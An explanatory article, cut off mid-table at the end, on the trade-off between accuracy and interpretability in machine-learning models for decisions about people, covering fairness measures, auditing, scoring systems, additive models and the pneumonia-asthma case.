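# Explainability versus performance in machine learning, and the risk of hidden bias

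## What black-box models, explainability and bias are

Explainability in machine learning is the ability to give true and usable reasons for a model's outputs. Performance is how well a model predicts cases it has not seen. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and benefit offices use models to make or guide decisions about people, and often have to choose between a model their staff can understand and one that may predict better but that nobody can understand. The choice also matters for bias, because a model may keep disadvantaging one group for years if nobody can see how it produces its outputs. Researchers dispute most of this, including whether more accurate models really are harder to understand.

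### How developers train and test a model

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. A training program fits the rule to past cases, rather than a programmer writing it by hand. Most of the models in dispute work on tabular data, which has rows and named columns. In a loan file, for example, each row is a past borrower. Most columns hold inputs, such as income, debts and missed payments, and one column, the target, holds the outcome to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the target column as closely as possible.

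A flexible model can closely match past records by fitting chance patterns in them, and then predict badly for the next applicant. Developers therefore split the data before they start. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual routine, in which developers fit several candidate models on the training data, compare them on separate validation data, choose the best, and only then run it on the test data. If developers look at the test data any earlier, their choices start to fit it, and the final score no longer reliably measures performance on unseen cases. Even a properly used test set may not represent the people to whom an organisation later applies the model.

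The simplest measure of test performance is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Accuracy is misleading when the outcome is rare. If 2 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, because most models output a score and someone has to choose the score above which to refuse a loan.

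AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case (someone who defaulted) above a random negative one (someone who did not). For example, if two borrowers who defaulted have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who repaid have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter. A filter with an AUC of 1 always scores a random spam email above a random legitimate one, while a filter with an AUC of 0.5 does so half the time, which is no better than guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the scores no longer work as probabilities.

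### What a person would have to follow

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches each output. How simple that is depends on the job, and Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that there can be no all-purpose definition. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use two narrower ideas to sort the methods they compare. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work out an output by hand. It is decomposable if a person can examine each part separately and see what it contributes.

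Logistic regression is decomposable. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A hypothetical lender might use z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt as a share of income). An applicant with two missed payments and debts worth half her income gets z = −0.4, a 40% risk of default. Without the missed payments, z would be −2 and the risk would be 12%. Anyone with a calculator can work out how much the missed payments raised her estimated risk, and can argue about whether 0.8 is a reasonable weight.

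A short decision tree is simulatable. It is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant has missed more than two payments and, if not, whether her debts exceed 40% of her income. Each path ends in a prediction. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight endings and fits on a card. Not every decision tree is simulatable, though, since no one can grasp one with thousands of branches. For this reason, Billa and colleagues limited ordinary trees to six levels.

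A boosted ensemble combines many such trees, often hundreds. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model's output is the sum of their outputs. With 500 trees of six levels, a person checking one applicant would trace up to 3,000 tests and add 500 numbers. The arithmetic is easy but explains almost nothing, because a missed payment changes the path through many trees at once, and its effect depends on the applicant's income, age of account and the rest of the file.

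A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A small network with 20 inputs and two inner layers of 100 units each has 12,301 adjustable numbers. The values in the inner layers don't correspond to any column in the loan file, so a person who reads even one of them has nothing to compare it with.

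Some models fall in between, notably the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input so a person can plot each input's effect.

### Complexity and secrecy

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin separates two reasons for this: the model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or it may be proprietary and kept secret by its owner. People often confuse the two, but they need different remedies. The lender's formula above would be a black box to applicants if the bank refused to publish it, and a court could fix that by ordering its release. Publishing every weight of a neural network would not make it understandable, because even the engineers who built it cannot follow it. A model can be opaque for both reasons. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again,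 is at least secret, and its calculation uses more than 130 factors.

When a model is opaque because of its complexity, developers can look for reasons in two ways. They can replace it with an interpretable model, which serves as its own explanation. Or they can keep it and add a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces after training. SHAP and LIME are the best-known tools for this. Billa and colleagues write that post hoc methods are approximations and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does. If a simpler model used to explain a black box matches it on 90% of outputs, then for 100 of every 1,000 applicants it explains a decision the black box did not make.

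A third approach is to audit a system's results rather than explain its reasons. An auditor tests the outputs for each group without needing to see inside the model, so audits work on both secret and complex models, provided the auditor can obtain the outputs.

### How bias gets in

A model is biased when its errors or scores systematically disadvantage a group of people. Suresh and Guttag consider the usual diagnosis, "biased data", too broad to act on. In their hypothetical example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. It had too few examples of women, so it improves when she collects more pictures of them. Her colleague is building a model to rate job candidates, and it rates women as less suitable. He also collects more records of women, but this doesn't help because the model is trained on human assessors' past ratings, which are a faulty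 target, and the new records have the same fault.

A skewed sample, which was the smile detector's problem, arises whenever data collection reaches some people more than others. Data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a model trained on ImageNet recognises bridegrooms less well in pictures from Pakistan or India.

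Bias can also enter through the inputs. The law forbids or limits discrimination on protected attributes, such as race and sex. Deleting those columns, a natural precaution, fails because other inputs can act as proxies for them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this precaution the "folk theory" of fair machine learning. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a ZIP code carries much of the same information as race. Several columns that each correlate only slightly with sex or race can together identify a person's group quite reliably. Deleting every proxy is seldom an option, because many are also relevant to the decision. For example, years of programming experience correlate with gender, but an employer hiring programmers has good reason to want to know them.

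The target can be a proxy as well, and this fault is harder to catch. Police forces record arrests, not crimes, so a model meant to predict crime predicts arrests instead. The same conduct leads to more arrests in heavily policed minority neighbourhoods. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom, so using diagnosis as the target understates how many women have the condition. Testing the model on unseen cases does not reveal the fault, because the test data contain the same faulty target and a model that predicts it perfectly gets a perfect score.

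Small groups are at risk of bias even when the sample is representative and the target is sound. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample contains few of its members, so the training program has little data to fit. The group may also need a different rule. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differs across ethnicities and between the sexes in complex ways, so one model for everybody may fit mainly the majority.

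Overall test scores make such failures easy to miss. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The model is right about 760 people in group A (95%) and 140 in group B (70%). The bank can truthfully report that the model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, or 90%, but that figure doesn't show the 25-point gap between the groups. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but accounts for 60 of the 100 errors. The smaller group B is, the less its errors lower the overall score. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants were in group B, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to almost 94%.

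Anyone who has the test results and knows each applicant's group can find this gap by counting, even if the model is a black box. Counting will not show why the model does worse on group B, or what to change.

### Measures of fairness

To measure bias between groups, people have to decide what should be equal. One option is the selection rate, so that the same share of each group gets a loan. Another is the error rate, so that people who would have repaid have the same chance of refusal whichever group they belong to. A third is calibration, which means that in every group, about 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be positive cases.

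These demands can conflict. For example, a rearrest score might take only two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and be calibrated for two groups of 100 defendants. If 50 people in group C and 10 in group D get the high score, calibration implies that police later rearrest 50 people in group C and 26 in group D. Among those never rearrested, 10 of 50 people in group C had the high score (20%), compared with 2 of 74 in group D (under 3%). So although the score means the same thing in both groups, people who are never rearrested are about seven times as likely to get the high score if they belong to group C.

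Better modelling would not generally remove the conflict between fairness criteria. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who are positive cases, and equal average scores across groups for people who are not. It proves that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Even approximate versions of the three conditions can hold together only if one of those two situations approximately holds. The proof makes no assumption about the scoring method, so it applies to a three-line rule, a neural network and a human judge. An organisation that uses an interpretable model must still choose which inequality to accept, though the model may make that choice easier to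 see.

### Four positions

Some people would use the most accurate model available, however complex, and audit its results. Rudin would use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She expects that the Rashomon set, which is all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best, will usually include one that people can understand. Researchers who work on post hoc methods would keep the black box where it predicts better and explain its outputs after training. Others hold that an organisation owes reasons to the people its model is used to assess, however accurate the model is.

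## The case for the most accurate model, checked by its results

People who would use the most accurate model available argue that each avoidable error harms someone, so anyone who asks for a less accurate model has to show what people gain in return. Suppose 5,000 women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A complex model detects 90% of the cancers, and a simple one detects 88% with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that picks the simple model misses 100 more cancers, and those women gain nothing from their doctors' ability to follow the model's reasoning. Supporters of this view rely on audits to guard against bias.

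### Breiman's Occam dilemma

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) makes the best-known technical case for putting accuracy first. Leo Breiman, a statistician, divided his profession into two cultures. One assumes that the process behind the data has a certain form, such as a linear formula, and estimates the weights. The other treats the process as unknown and judges any rule by how well it predicts unseen cases. Breiman argued for the second, though he guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first.

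Much of Breiman's evidence came from comparing single decision trees with random forests. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a slightly altered copy of the data and with some randomness in the choice of tests, and combines their predictions by vote. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he reported. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for predicting diabetes. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

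Breiman also doubted that simple models give people better information. In one example, he used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced that to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%. The regression's weights suggested that inputs 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than the guess. To find out what the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the errors increased. Inputs 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. This is a single small data set, but it shows that a readable model that predicts badly can mislead people about which inputs matter.

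Several statisticians replied in the same issue. Bradley Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, had built a scorecard with 27 inputs and 162 weights that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, though he did not claim that this would happen on every data set. Rudin (2025) objected in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's "simple" models were apparently only linear models and trees that had not been properly optimised.

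The replies matter to the moral argument as well as the technical one. If an interpretable model makes no more errors than a black box, the argument from avoidable harm gives no reason to prefer the black box.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already use treatments they cannot fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical models are applying a standard that suits structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete, which medical theory is not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them.

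Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They developed and died of the disease more often than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

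Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements either. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial has to guess how far its result applies, and may be unable to explain the guess. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients offsets the lost accuracy. He proposes that regulators treat a model much as they treat a drug, approving it for named tasks, requiring trials against current practice, and checking its accuracy after hospitals start using it.

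London applies the same reasoning to a well-known case of apparent bias. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The researchers who reported this preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma on the score. London replies that the network's scores were right about who would die under usual care and wrong only as a guide to who needed care most. His remedy is to decide what a model will be used for and validate it for that use.

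That remedy is difficult to apply. The network would have passed a test on the hospital's own records, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too. Someone had to suspect the problem before designing a test to catch it. London also restricts his argument to fields where causal knowledge is limited, as it often is in medicine. A benefit office, by contrast, applies rules that legislators wrote, so each correct decision has a reason, whether or not a model can supply it.

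Even within medicine, the argument may not apply to every use. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally good case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability itself in a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises under the same title, *Against Interpretability*. Krishnan first objects that the term is unclear. Calling a model "understandable" might mean that people understand its prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it, and they can understand one without the others. A complete record of a neural network's activity would show what caused an output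 but not whether it was reasonable. She compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

Krishnan's other objection is that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability. An employer that wants to avoid discriminating can test for discrimination directly, and insisting on an interpretable model may rule out other ways to reach that goal. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability.

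Her first objection is weak against small models. In the loan formula given earlier, the weight on missed payments helps determine the score, and an applicant can dispute it. Her second objection is strongest when an organisation can state its goal and measure progress towards it, such as narrowing a gap in approval rates. It is weaker when nobody has thought to measure the harm, because people sometimes discover such harms by looking at how a model works.

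### Testing a decider by running it again

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that a model is in some ways easier to test for bias than a person is. A loan officer may not know why she refused an applicant, and no one can rerun her decision with the applicant's sex changed. With a model, an auditor can score the same file repeatedly, changing one entry to see whether the score changes, or run last year's 10,000 applicants through it and count the refusals in each group.

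When the model has no column for sex or race, counting refusals by group is more informative than changing the protected attribute. Changing an attribute that the model never receives cannot change the score, even if other columns act as proxies for it, but the refusal rates would still show any difference between groups.

An auditor with the training data, the training procedure and the finished model could investigate almost anything. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines what a regulator should do when they can take in only a short summary of a complex model's behaviour. The regulator can ban complex models or allow them under supervision.

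The lender in their analysis wants scores that predict repayment with the smallest average squared error. The regulator wants to minimise that error plus a penalty:

λ × (average score of majority applicants − average score of minority applicants)

The number λ sets how much predictive quality the regulator would give up to narrow the gap. Its ideal score for an applicant with file x turns out to be:

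p(x) − λ / (2m(1 − m)) × (m(x) − m)

Here p(x) is the true probability of repayment, m is the majority's share of all applicants, and m(x) is its share among people with that file. If m is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the fraction in the middle is about 0.31. If 60% of people with a given type of file belong to the majority, the regulator would like a score about 6 percentage points above the repayment probability. The model can make this adjustment without data on any individual's group, because the adjustment depends only on the file.

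Under a ban, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few inputs, and the regulator controls the whole formula. Both sides lose the predictive value of the other inputs. Under supervision, the lender may use any model, and the regulator runs a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen inputs. The regulator requires the weights in that regression to take particular values, but the lender can otherwise design the model as it likes. Blattner and colleagues call the regression an "explainer", but it works as an audit, since it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

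How much an audit achieves therefore depends on which inputs it checks. In an example from Blattner and colleagues, a manager's model scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. The company could check how the scores vary with degrees, because degrees account for more of the differences between applicants. But the model could then keep penalising gaps, and if women have more gaps, they would still get lower scores. An audit that looked at gaps would catch this. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the concern is a difference between groups, the best inputs to check are those that best predict group membership, even if they predict the outcome less well. They also prove that supervision works better than a ban whenever the difference between what the lender and the regulator want is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

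### The test on credit data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models to predict whether each person would default within 24 months, and kept a fifth of the files for testing. The complex model was a boosted ensemble with 518 inputs, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The researchers approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. A "general" audit checked the five inputs that best predicted repayment, while a "targeted" audit checked the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority.

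| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Both gaps measure the majority's lead over minority applicants. With no audit, the complex model predicted best but had the largest gaps, so accuracy alone did not help minority applicants. The targeted audit almost closed the approval gap and raised the error by about 10%. Restricting the lender to its preferred simple model raised the error by 18% and left a gap of 1.8 points. On these figures, both the lender and minority applicants would have been worse off under a ban on complex models than under the targeted audit.

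The approval gap disappeared at a cut-off of 85%, but a 4-point gap in average scores remained, slightly larger than under the regulator's simple model. A lender that used another cut-off, or used the scores to set interest rates, might still treat the groups differently. Everyone in the data had already obtained a card, so the test does not show what would happen to people whom lenders turn away. The simple model was also weak. A GAM or a carefully built scorecard like Hoadley's would have been a much harder test of the claim that complexity is worthwhile.

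### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs to know who belongs to which group. The credit files did not record race, so Blattner and colleagues inferred it from names and addresses, as US regulators do. They combined all ethnic and racial minorities into one category. A gap of zero for the combined category could hide a disadvantage for one minority offset by an advantage for another. Splitting the category would reveal this but leave fewer people in each part. If an auditor finds 10 errors among 100 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%, a range too wide to establish most gaps.

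The auditor also needs data. The regulator in the credit study had enough of the lender's data to fit its own ideal model and work out what the audited weights should be. A regulator whom a company allows only to submit test cases could not do that. Some data do not exist, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Outcomes for the people it accepted arrive late, after two years in the credit study. Blattner and colleagues add that when results are bad, a regulator looking only at outcomes may be unable to tell a bad model from bad luck.

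Even complete data will not help an auditor who looks for the wrong thing. The researchers' targeted audit worked because they had already decided that the problem was a gap between majority and minority applicants. When they considered losses in a recession instead, they had to build a separate audit around different information. Auditors who accept a faulty target will miss the harm it causes. This could easily have happened with a US health algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of how ill they were.

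Audit results also go out of date. In his reply to Breiman, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be better for predictions in conditions much like those in the data, such as short-term flood forecasts. But he noted that many predictions concern different conditions, where some understanding of the underlying process matters more. Hoadley made a similar point about lending, where the population of borrowers changes over time. Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months and limited the influence of individual inputs so that a change in one would do less damage.

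Complex models have a theoretical advantage when the patient population changes. Suppose a hospital with older patients buys a model trained on younger ones, and patients with the same symptoms and medical history face the same risk in both groups. A flexible model that has learned the correct risk for every type of patient will work at the new hospital, but a simple model that leaves out a relevant input will not, because its weights partly reflect the mix of patients in the original data. Blattner and colleagues prove a version of this, but they set aside the problem of limited data. In practice, the training data may include few older patients, and the relation between symptoms and risk may differ between hospitals.

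In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a model will work elsewhere, or from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement. London's requirement of repeated checks and testing on varied data sets addresses the first concern, but it requires a new study whenever conditions change. A trial of doctors using the model would address the second, since testing the model alone cannot show when doctors will trust it when they shouldn't.

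### Whether the choice requires moral values

Philosophers have often held that no one can choose between accuracy and interpretability on technical grounds alone. They usually rely on the argument from inductive risk, according to which every method risks some errors, and choosing which errors to risk depends on how bad they would be. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that in some settings the choice needs no moral values. In their view, there is a real trade-off, and so a hard choice, only when two aims conflict and neither option is clearly better overall.

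Accuracy and interpretability may not conflict when the data are tabular and the columns meaningful, because a simple model may then predict as well as a complex one. In other settings, one aim clearly outweighs the other. Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, and since nobody fully understands how proteins fold, accurate predictions matter more for now than an interpretable model. Grote and Buchholz also know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas there is a theorem showing that fairness criteria conflict with each other.

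They limit their claim to well-specified tasks and models trained on labelled examples, and they accept that some cases may have no purely technical solution. Decisions about people seem to be such cases when a black box predicts better. Mistakes in these decisions harm the people being judged, such as applicants wrongly refused a loan, whereas a wrong protein structure wastes a laboratory's time. Before anyone can say that accuracy clearly outweighs interpretability in lending, someone must decide how much an applicant's interest in knowing the reasons should count.

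Auditing the results also requires moral choices. Blattner and colleagues had to choose a value for λ before they could calculate what their regulator wanted. They chose one that made the scores of the regulator's preferred complex model uncorrelated with minority status. A smaller λ would have allowed better predictions but a wider gap, and they could not have determined which to prefer from any amount of credit data.

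## The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, there is usually a model that is both accurate and understandable. Where such a model exists, a court or bank that uses a black box instead takes on extra risk for no benefit. When Rudin first made this argument, she had worked on prediction problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and lending, and she wrote that she had not yet found one that needed a black box.

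### What people can do with a readable model

Rudin formed her view on a project for New York City's power grid. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions, using dispatchers' typed repair notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the power engineers could understand a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy, and that researchers miss this gain when they compare algorithms on a fixed data set. This is her own account of one project, which had no second team using a black box for comparison.

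An interpretable model also makes it easier to use facts missing from the data. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. She can check whether a five-line formula already accounts for the seriousness of the crime, but if the risk score comes from a black box, she can't tell and so doesn't know how far to adjust the score.

Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 5% of forms with five entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 73% of forms with 130 entries, roughly the number on the COMPAS form.

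### Scoring systems, rule lists and trees

Scoring systems are among the oldest interpretable models. The user adds up a few whole-number points and looks up the total in a table. The criminologist Ernest Burgess designed one in 1928 to predict parole violations, and it gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". It was easy to follow and openly prejudiced. A readable model can still be unfair, but critics can see which parts to challenge.

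Modern algorithms use data to choose the points, which Burgess's generation chose by hand. One of them, RiskSLIM, produced a five-item scoring system that estimates the risk that police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. The prisoner gets one point each for having at least two prior arrests, having a longer record, having any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24 at release. Prisoners aged 40 or over lose a point. The risks for totals from −1 to 4 are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. If he were 30, he would have 1 point and a risk of 50.0%.

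A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. The algorithm CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if he or she is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
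- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list uses sex, a protected attribute, and a defence lawyer can see that immediately.

To find models like these, an algorithm looks for the one that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where size is the number of rules, leaves or items. The developer chooses λ, which is the amount of extra error worth accepting to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 training cases, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 100 of them.

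The formula is hard to minimise because 20 possible items, each worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5, allow about 7 × 10²⁰ scoring systems. Developers can round the weights of a logistic regression instead, but the results tend to be less accurate. CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of rule lists without checking each one individually. On the Florida records, it found the best list and proved it was the best in under a minute.

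These algorithms are central to Rudin's reply to Breiman. The trees Breiman graded B for prediction came from CART, a method he had helped create in 1984. CART picks the test that best separates the cases, then does the same within each branch. It never revisits an earlier choice, even if a different first test would have allowed a better tree. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely produces one of the near-best trees, even after many runs on different samples. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook this weakness in one training method for a limit on trees in general.

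Rudin also considers the linear models in Breiman's comparison too simple. A linear formula has to change the score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of rearrest falls as people get older and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow that pattern.

### Additive models and how to fit them

A GAM replaces each weight in a linear formula with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

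g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In a model that predicts death from pneumonia, E[y] is a patient's probability of dying, and g converts it into log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds its terms. β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for input j. The last sum covers the chosen pairs, and a developer can display each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. A pair term is useful when the effect of one input depends on another. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest adults.

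Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds. In Caruana and colleagues' model, being 86 adds about 0.35, so an 86-year-old whose other terms are all zero has a total of −1.85 and a risk of 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk to about 30% or more. A doctor can read each of these contributions off a graph.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds the curves out of small decision trees, using one input at a time:

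1. Give every patient the same starting prediction, the average risk, and calculate the error for each patient.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors using only the first input, say age. Multiply its output by a small number, such as 0.01, and add the result to the age curve.
3. Recalculate the errors and do the same with the next input, until every input has had a turn.
4. Return to age and repeat the cycle, often thousands of times.
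5. Keep the curves fixed, rank the pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors, and fit terms for the best few in the same way.

In an ordinary boosted ensemble, each tree can test several inputs, so nobody can separate their effects. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the trees for an input such as age use only that input and add up to a single curve with small steps. The developer can discard the trees and keep the curve as a table. Because each tree changes the curve only slightly, two correlated inputs tend to share an effect, whereas with large changes the input that came first would get most of it. Developers usually repeat the training on many resampled datasets and average the curves. Where the curves disagree, the average is uncertain.

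Some interpretable models are much easier to follow than others. Pair terms, for example, improve accuracy but make a model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with a model of bicycle rentals, in which the effect of the hour of day is spread over one curve and seven heat maps. The paper instead draws separate curves for different conditions, such as one for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and one for days off. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heat maps.

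### How a readable model exposed a false lesson

The pneumonia network that London defended came from a mid-1990s US project to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one of the project's data sets, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The researchers discovered the asthma problem through a less accurate method they were also testing, not by examining the network. This method learned rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Because that pattern was in the records, they concluded that the network must have learned it too. They could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma in several ways, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have other faults they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received especially quick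 care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pair terms to another of the project's data sets. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above boosted trees (0.849), a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It had 56 terms, made up of one curve for each of the 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pair terms.

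The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed the latter two patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, explains that the old rules had not covered chest pain or heart disease, although the network had probably learned those patterns too. A crude interpretable model may leave out the pattern that makes a more complex model dangerous, and people cannot find that pattern by reading the crude model. This is a reason to want interpretable models that are also accurate.

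The heart-rate curve revealed a different fault. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes most healthy adults, because the data contained no rates in that range. Hospital staff had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rates were normal or unmeasured. Testing the model on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed this, but the model could have made errors at a hospital that recorded the actual rates.

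A developer can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve at an average contribution of zero, so removing one does not shift the predictions overall. But the decision to repair the term has to come from medical knowledge, because the test records contain the same misleading pattern and a repaired model may well score worse on them. The records also cannot show how far to raise the asthma curve, since that depends on what happens to asthmatic patients who do not get intensive care.

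Much larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs. Their GAM with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.783, about the same as boosted trees (0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient. For one high-risk patient, a doctor could see that the largest contributions came from repeated hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. But reading every curve would be a huge task, and a false pattern the model had learned about a rare condition could easily go unnoticed.

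### The FICO credit data

FICO, the credit-scoring company, supplied loan data for a 2018 contest to explain black-box models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers assumed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. The data had 23 inputs from borrowers' credit histories, and the target was whether they defaulted. The borrowers were unusually risky, so defaults were much more common than in ordinary lending.

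Rudin and colleagues compared several methods over ten test samples:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

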